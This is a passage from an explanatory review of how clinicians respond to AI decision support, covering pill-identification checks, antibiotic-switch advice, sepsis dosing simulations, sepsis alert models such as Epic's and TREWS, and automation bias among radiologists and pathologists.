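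The more accurate AI would still help on average even in the worst case, where pharmacists follow every wrong verdict and b is zero. If the plain verdict is right 98.46% of the time and pharmacists respond to right verdicts as they did in the trial, they would accept 97.7% of correctly filled bottles and catch 90.4% of wrong drugs. Both rates are higher than when pharmacists work alone, so the loss of vigilance is not a good reason to prefer a less accurate AI here.

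Counting the remaining errors could still understate the risk they pose. Kim and colleagues found that 93% of the model's misidentifications in their test set involved pills of the same colour and shape. People probably confuse these pills too, so the AI would be least useful as a second check on the drugs that look most alike.

### Interrupting only when the AI disagrees

Hiding the AI's answer until pharmacists have given their own is one way to keep them thinking. Kim and colleagues compared the usual display, shown from the start, with one that appeared only if the pharmacist's answer conflicted with the AI's. Pharmacists could then confirm or change their answer.

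In 837 of the 1,031 of these interruptions that were analyzed, the pharmacist had been right and the AI wrong. Pharmacists make few mistakes on this task, so an AI that is right 79% of the time will usually be wrong when the two disagree. Warnings like these would soon produce alert fatigue. If the model had its normal accuracy, most disagreements would probably be due to pharmacists' mistakes, and the same design might work well.

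Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an interruption, compared with 6.1 points when the verdict was visible from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that interruption and disagreement always occurred together, so they can't tell which one caused the change. The high share of wrong interruptions would explain much of the change. Earlier experiments they review also conflict on whether people decide more accurately when they see advice before or after forming their own view.

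### Moving patients from drips to tablets

Hospitals often start antibiotics through a drip and change to tablets once the patient improves. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* reports that an early change can shorten the stay, reduce infections from the drip line and free nurses for other work, but that 19% of patients in England remain on the drip despite meeting the criteria for stopping it. The Imperial College team had previously built a model to encourage earlier switching. In *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, the model's output suggested that almost all patients could take tablets by the fourth day, judging by their clinical measurements.

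The team then tested how clinicians respond to such advice in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published online in December 2025. The 42 participants came from 23 UK hospitals, and 26 of them were consultants, the most senior grade. Each read 12 vignettes about patients on a drip and decided whether to switch them to tablets. They saw the usual clinical information for every vignette, and for some they also saw the AI's advice, with explanations they could open.

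Many decisions were the same with and without the AI, and clinicians took about as long to make them. When the AI gave wrong advice, clinicians could recognise and ignore it. Where decisions did differ, the AI had moved clinicians towards keeping patients on the drip (odds ratio for switching off the drip 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). If half of clinicians would have switched a patient without the AI, this odds ratio means that about 12% would switch with it, though the confidence interval allows anything from 3% to 33%.

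The clearest change came in a single vignette, where most clinicians without the AI switched the patient and most clinicians with it did not. In the real case, the hospital had not switched the patient either. A second tool on the same screen, based on written guidelines, also advised against switching, so the change can't be attributed to the AI alone.

The model in this trial was meant to get patients off drips sooner, but it had its clearest effect when it advised leaving them on. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account by CAMO-Net, the research network behind the trial, links this to the culture of caution that clinicians described in interviews. Doctors are seldom blamed for keeping a patient on a drip for an extra day, but they may have to explain a relapse if they stop it too early. If clinicians accept cautious advice more readily than bold advice,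 a tool that gives both equally often will still make care more cautious, and hospitals could give longer courses of intravenous antibiotics than before.

The trial is too small to support CAMO-Net's further claim that the clinicians' handling of wrong advice challenges worries about automation bias. About 21 of the 42 participants saw each vignette with the AI, and the rest saw it without. If wrong advice had raised the share of clinicians making a mistake from 50% to 75%, a comparison of that size would miss the change more often than not. The volunteers came through personal networks and the mailing list of an infection society, and a third of them specialised in infectious diseases. They spent about two and a half minutes on each vignette without interruption. Junior doctors on a busy ward might well respond differently.

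The explanations had little chance to influence clinicians, who opened them in only 9% of the cases in which they were available. Only about half of the clinicians ever opened one. Reading an explanation took about a quarter of the time spent on a case, which is a lot on a ward round. Clinicians also have no reason to open an explanation if they don't notice that the advice has influenced them. Half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although the overall analysis found that it had made them less likely to switch.

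### Dosing advice in intensive care

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, can make a patient's blood pressure collapse. Intensive-care doctors treat this with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill. The best dose for a particular patient is often unknown, so researchers can't mark a dose right or wrong as they can when someone identifies a pill from a photograph. They measure how much advice changes the dose a doctor chooses, or they test advice so extreme that nearly every specialist would reject it.

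Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, took the first approach with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor worked through 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four as practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. For some patients they saw only the record. For others they also saw a chart of what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, doses recommended by a model called the AI Clinician, or those recommended doses with an explanation. The AI Clinician had learned from the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis in Boston. The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the group of past patients on which the advice was based.

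Doctors who saw the AI's advice chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw only the record. The average difference was 85 millilitres an hour when the advice came with an explanation, and 70 when doctors saw the chart of other doctors' doses instead. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with either kind of AI advice and by 0.04 with the chart. The differences were statistically significant for the AI advice but not for the chart. The averages were calculated from the size of each difference, whether the dose was higher or lower, so chance differences between doctors add to them, and the true effect of the advice is probably smaller than 90 millilitres an hour.

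The explanation had no measurable added effect. Doctors rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. Some commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. Such explanations are difficult to design because a model may detect patterns that doctors don't recognise, and an accurate account of those patterns may look like a mistake.

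### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

The same group then built a more realistic test that included dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a mock intensive-care unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses, then saw a recommendation on a large screen and could change the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

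The researchers invented all the recommendations. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses of fluid, vasopressor or both. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let the other 13 unsafe recommendations go ahead. The paper's abstract gives a 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who did not stop the advice and asked for a senior opinion instead. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected it. The abstract's 29% for safe advice includes no such requests, so the two rates are not comparable.

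If doctors behaved this way with a more accurate system, most of their interventions would be unnecessary. If ten recommendations in every thousand were unsafe, for example, doctors would stop about eight of those ten, but also about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation may do no harm if the doctor's own dose is also safe. But a system that was better than doctors would lose much of its advantage, and the doctors supervising it would have little practice in spotting the rare unsafe recommendation.

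Doctors who reject advice can still be influenced by it. After seeing unsafe recommendations, the doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. For fluid it was the other way round, with a change of 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. To allow for the different sizes of the recommendations, Festor and colleagues also calculated influence as a fraction:

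influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it completely. For example, a doctor who first chooses a dose of 0.2, sees a recommendation of 0.6 and settles on 0.3 has a score of 0.25. That doctor may sincerely report rejecting the advice and still give a dose 50% higher than the original. Counting only whether doctors stopped the recommendation would miss this change. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence scores between safe and unsafe advice.

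Doctors who were strongly influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection. Requests for senior help rose from 40% before the doctors saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked 70% of the time, compared with 28% for experienced doctors. So a tool like this may be safer for junior doctors when a senior colleague is available, though in many hospitals senior doctors are asleep or busy with other patients at night.

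Colleagues can also persuade doctors to allow an unsafe dose. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and made up to three attempts to persuade the doctor not to stop the machine. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe dose go ahead. Two is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but real nurses and doctors know each other and may argue more persuasively than a script.

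Real errors may be harder to catch than these, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge. They made the unsafe doses extreme so that specialists would agree they were unsafe, and doctors in a pilot test agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A recommendation that was only moderately too high would probably get past more than 17% of doctors. The doctors also had as much time as they wanted and wrote down their own doses before seeing the recommendation. If an order screen fills in the recommended dose before the doctor has chosen one, the doctor has no independent dose to compare it with.

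### Where the doctors looked

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard against bad advice, so that a doctor who sees an odd recommendation can read the reasons for it, find them weak and reject it. The doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses to test this. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed data from the 19 doctors for whom the equipment worked.

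Four explanations accompanied each recommendation. One described how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. A third listed the five most important measurements, and the fourth listed the three past patients who had most influenced the advice.

The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. Almost all of the increase came from looking at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. In their own analysis of the gaze data, Festor and colleagues found that doctors did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. The doctors most likely rejected the unsafe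 dose because it was far from the one they had already chosen, and felt no need to find out what had gone wrong.

The experiment did not fairly test whether a good explanation can help a doctor reject a bad recommendation, because Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations for a given patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. Even a close reading would have given the doctor no new clue that a dose was dangerous. All four explanations also appeared together, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

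It does cast doubt on asking doctors what they find useful. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one. In an earlier experiment with people outside medicine, which Nagendran and colleagues discuss, participants followed advice more when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. An explanation that people don't read carefully may make wrong advice more convincing.

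### Doctors who improve on weak advice

A doctor can accept a recommended dose, reject it, or treat it as a reason to think again and arrive at a better dose than either the recommendation or their own first choice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found signs of the third response in an experiment with 228 critical care physicians in the United States, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

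The researchers first compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 sepsis patients had received. The AI did better than the doctors overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then ran an experiment using six complex decisions on which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time.

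The joint-accuracy formula gives a lower limit on how often the physicians chose the best treatment when the advice was wrong. Even if they followed the advice every time it was right, those decisions would account for only 31.8 of the 56.3 percentage points. The other 24.5 points must come from the 68.2% of decisions in which the advice was wrong, so the physicians chose the best treatment in at least 36% of those.

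A second group of physicians, who received less prescriptive advice, chose the best treatment less often, in 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a weak one, probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. But the 31.8% score is for the advice itself, and physicians working without any AI might have scored higher than that.

The type of decision may also matter. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found in interviews and case studies that critical care clinicians disliked advice on standard steps, such as giving fluid for low blood pressure. They were more open to advice when they already saw several reasonable options, such as how much fluid to give. Showing them that their peers agreed on a different action led many to second-guess their first choice. That helps when the first choice was wrong, but it can also lead a doctor to abandon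 a correct dose.

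## Sepsis warnings in hospital wards

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so hospitals want to recognise sepsis quickly. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, report more than 1.7 million cases a year in the United States, with at least 350,000 adults dying in hospital or being discharged to a hospice.

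The intensive-care doctors in the dosing experiments already knew their patients had sepsis. On an ordinary ward, somebody has to notice it first, and early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many other illnesses.

### From a score to an alert

A sepsis model calculates a predictive score from vital signs, blood results, age and other entries in the patient's record. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic records. It produces a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

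The hospital also has to decide who receives the alert. The protocol for a Saudi trial described below, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, sends it to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and requires a nurse and a doctor to acknowledge it. Sepsis Watch instead alerts a rapid-response nurse, who reviews the case and escalates it if necessary. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this arrangement is associated with faster antibiotics. However, one nurse then has to deal with most of the false alarms, which are usually numerous.

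### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 30 of whom develop sepsis, and uses a sepsis warning score that flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. The score flags 24 of the 30 patients with sepsis and misses six. It also flags 97 of the 970 other patients, so only 24 of the 121 alerts, or about one in five, are correct.

The share of alerts that are right is called the positive predictive value. It depends on how common the condition is:

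positive predictive value = (s × r) / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Here r is the share of patients who develop sepsis, s is the share of those patients the score flags (its sensitivity), and f is the share of patients who don't develop sepsis but are flagged anyway. If the same score ran in a unit where 20% of patients developed sepsis, 67% of its alerts would be correct. Halving the false-alarm rate on the original wards would raise the share of correct alerts only from 20% to 33%.

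The example assumes each patient is scored only once. In practice, a score that updates every 15 minutes is checked against the threshold 96 times a day, so one patient can set off many alerts.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Epic model before anyone outside the company published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with whether patients went on to develop sepsis, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 7% of the stays. The researchers left out stays in which the score could have triggered a live alert, so the model's warnings could not have changed the patients' care.

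The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63, well below what the company had reported.

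At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 33%, while flagging the same share of stays at random would have caught about 18%. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

A correct alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient. Of the 843 cases the model caught, clinicians had given timely antibiotics in 660 but not in the other 183. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of these. A ward that learned to dismiss the alerts, as prescribers dismiss most medication alerts, would have been right most of the time, but would also have dismissed the alerts for those 183 patients.

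Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. One of the investigators told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, but had not made a mistake in its analysis. Experts also often disagree about when sepsis begins. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study at three hospitals in which reviewers of the same charts agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases.

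### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor was already worried.

In a hypothetical case, a patient looks flushed and confused at 10:00. Her doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at 10:20 the model's sepsis score for her crosses the threshold. At 11:00 a blood result shows that her kidneys are failing, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation credits the model with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score crossed the threshold.

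*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation) before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The team calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late scores.

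| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians acted as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks strong in the top row but useless in the bottom row, even though the patients are the same. Only the bottom row is relevant to whether an alert could give a doctor new information. That result is also consistent with a study by Burgin and colleagues, cited in the paper, in which the model did not lead to faster antibiotic treatment.

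The model copying clinicians explains only part of the drop. Any score will do worse early in a stay, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though less steeply than that of Epic's model.

The bottom row may also slightly understate the model's performance. The team used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition about five hours after admission, usually after the orders were placed, while other patients stayed a median of 86 hours. A patient who stayed for days without any of these orders therefore had far more chances to reach a high score.

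### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic designed it to address criticisms of the first version, including its use of antibiotic orders. In August 2025 the company said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

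Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
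| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version's performance also depends much less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the team counted only scores from before the first relevant order.

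The model was best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it in Cleveland, yet a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. These figures count each patient once. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

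A hospital can't copy its alert threshold from another hospital. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, while Emory could catch the same share at a threshold of 37, with far fewer false alarms.

The absence of an alert is weak evidence that a patient is safe. The model misses 40% of cases at these thresholds, and it gives no reliable score in the first hour until the laboratory has reported a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition during that period, and the team excluded them from the accuracy figures. A nurse who is reassured by the lack of an alert could make an omission error with any of these patients, though the validation did not measure whether nurses do this.

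Clinicians' suspicion also affects which patients count as cases. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis everyone missed would be counted as not having it, though they are the ones an alert is meant to find. Clinicians also saw the alerts during the study, so a false alarm could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help turn it into a recorded case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the second problem was small.

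Another study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that excluding scores recorded after clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics lowered accuracy slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. The large drop in accuracy in Michigan therefore does not occur with every sepsis score, and each model needs to be checked this way, preferably under more than one definition.

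### What clinicians did with TREWS alerts

A high AUROC doesn't show that anyone acts on the alerts. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool from Johns Hopkins University, is better known for how clinicians used it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where TREWS replaced a rule that triggered a pop-up whenever a patient had two general signs of inflammation and one sign of organ damage. TREWS prompts a clinician to evaluate the patient and then confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis.

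Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, followed the system's use at five hospitals for two years. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts. They gave these alerts much more attention than clinicians in Seoul gave the medication alerts. A confirmation records the clinician's opinion, so the 38% is not comparable with the share of Epic alerts that met a formal definition of sepsis. It also doesn't show how often clinicians confirmed a false alarm or dismissed a true one.

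A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, out of 590,736 it had monitored, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than where nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and how they presented. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% and 18%.

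### Whether prompt responses saved lives

Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and their reasons may have been related to patients' chances of survival. They quickly confirm an alert for a patient with a fever and an obvious chest infection, but may not for a patient with vague confusion and a normal temperature, who may also be harder to treat.

Selection of this kind could produce the whole difference. For example, 100 flagged patients with sepsis might include 60 with obvious symptoms and a 13% risk of death, and 40 with obscure symptoms and a 21% risk. Suppose clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the obscure ones, and that confirming an alert doesn't change a patient's risk of death. The prompt group then contains 48 obvious and 16 obscure cases and has a death rate of 15.0%. The late group contains 12 obvious and 24 obscure cases and has a death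 rate of 18.3%. The gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for presentation and severity, which should remove some of this effect, but they could adjust only for what was in the record, and doctors notice things at the bedside that nobody types in. Staffing could also distort the comparison. When two doctors cover four wards at night, patients wait longer for a response to an alert and for all their other care. A bias in the other direction would arise if clinicians went first to the patients who looked worst. The prompt group would then have been sicker than the record showed, and the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points.

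A more basic difficulty is that every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert. Even if prompt confirmation saved lives, the study could not show that the alerts had made clinicians prompt, because some would have recognised sepsis just as early without them. In the Vimercate trial, the software hid some reminders from doctors, who dealt with a third of those problems anyway.

Later accounts often omit this distinction. Henry and colleagues found that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. The review *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* presents this difference as the result of introducing TREWS. The data are consistent with a benefit from TREWS but don't establish it.

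### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

The systematic review, published in 2026, also covers two randomized trials of alerts in emergency departments. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, the alert appeared in the record and a message went to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and over 28 days patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist. In the other, at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50, because clinicians there were already fast.

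The largest trial took place on ordinary wards and used no machine learning. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024; in print March 2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, studied 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first the software hid the alerts on all 45 wards, as in a silent trial. About every two months, it began showing them on five more wards, in random order.

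After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). But the raw death rates were nearly the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, according to the summary by Critical Care Reviews.

The adjustment is reasonable in principle. The wards switched over in stages, so most patients with visible alerts came later, and the pandemic had arrived by then. On admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. Equal death rates in a sicker group could mean that the alerts helped, but the estimated size of the benefit depends on how well a statistical model accounts for the pandemic.

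The changes in treatment look too small to explain the reported benefit. The trial reported one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, about 30 of whom would have had an alert. In the raw figures, when alerts were shown, about one more of those 30 patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, about two more received fluids, and two or three more started new antibiotics at some point on the ward. To account for the death avoided, about one in every four or five of these extra treatments would have had to save a life. Some patients may have benefited from getting the same antibiotics earlier or from closer observation, but calls to the rapid-response team and admissions to intensive care did not change measurably.

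The alerts may also have done harm. Patients on wards with visible alerts had more emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest, more new dialysis, and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. They had fewer new drug-resistant organisms and needed vasopressors less often. The uncertainty about the pandemic applies to these results as much as to the deaths.

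Two recent non-randomized studies also found lower mortality. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, published in 2025, used records of 718,000 patients from four English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after sepsis screening began, but deaths had already been falling. After the investigators adjusted for that trend, the reduction remained significant in two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

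Several hospitals in South Korea introduced an AI warning system for cardiac arrest at different times. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) includes 8,336 admissions with sepsis. In-hospital mortality was 9.8% under standard care and 6.7% with the system, an adjusted reduction of 22%. Among patients with alerts, clinicians stepped up antibiotics an average of 2.6 hours sooner with the system, but the confidence interval ran from about 11 hours sooner to 5 hours later. Any benefit from the system may have come from care other than faster antibiotics. Other improvements at the hospitals over the same period could also explain the lower mortality.

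## Image readers shown wrong findings, and readers who lose the tool

In experiments, image readers, including some with many years of practice, have often followed wrong advice about an image, even though such advice should be easy to check by looking at the same image.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide whether a woman needs further tests. Next to each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

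The researchers simulated the AI system and its suggestions, including a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image) like those in real products. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and the years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

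| Radiologists | Average experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. With these values, the joint-accuracy formula gives about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. The inexperienced group would have done better by copying every suggestion, because they followed most of the wrong ones and did not follow a fifth of the right ones.

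The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of their errors the wrong suggestions caused. The score also counts every wrong category as one error, even though mistaking a suspicious finding for a harmless one could delay a cancer diagnosis, while confusing two categories that both mean a woman is healthy does no harm. Sánchez adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no real consequences.

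The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice would send healthy women for more tests. A smaller experiment on brain scans found the same pattern and did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. In scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The experiment had too few readers at each level to show that experience protects radiologists in general, and experience didn't fully protect the five experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

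### Why a pathology experiment found a much lower rate

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Each specialist judged 20 images alone and, after two weeks, judged them again with estimates from a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing.

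In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a specialist who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the 25% threshold when the AI was also wrong. Goddard preferred this measure, and the result falls within the 6% to 11% reported in the thesis.

Rosbach and colleagues could use this measure because they had a record of each unaided judgment. The radiologists saw the suggested category from the start, so the mammogram figures include mistakes they would have made anyway. The denominators also differ. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, while the mammogram percentages in the last column cover only readings with a wrong suggestion.

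A rough conversion brings the results closer together. Suppose the radiologists would have rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly without any suggestion, as they did with correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions, which came with 30% of the readings, then lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points for very experienced radiologists and 60 points for inexperienced ones. They therefore caused errors in about 11% of all readings by the very experienced group and 18% of those by the inexperienced group. These are probably overestimates, since the radiologists would have scored below 80% without the correct suggestions. Most of the pathology specialists had more than 15 years of experience, so 11% is the fairer figure to compare with their 7%.

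The specialists also moved from wrong to right in 29 cases where the AI was right, so when they switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, they were wrong slightly more often than right. But with no time limit, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points with AI. Both results are possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, which determines whether the laboratory runs the test.

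The specialists gave their two estimates two weeks apart. People often judge the same image differently on different days, so some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how many. The gap also meant that the first estimate did little to protect the specialists from being swayed by the AI. In the sepsis simulation, by contrast, doctors wrote down their own dose immediately before they saw the recommendation.

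### What time pressure changed

The specialists judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown. They switched from right to wrong equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 estimates each. The switches took them further from the truth with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it, but the errors varied so widely in size that chance could easily produce this difference between two sets of 19.

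Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the specialists moved towards the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 similar to the influence score in the sepsis simulation. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise. Their score counts any change, even one away from the advice. For example, a specialist who first estimates 30%, sees the AI's 50% and then answers 20% gets a score of 0.25. Day-to-day variation in a specialist's estimates therefore raises the score, and hurried estimates probably vary more.

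Under the countdown, relying on the AI reduced the specialists' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases waiting rather than by a clock on the screen.

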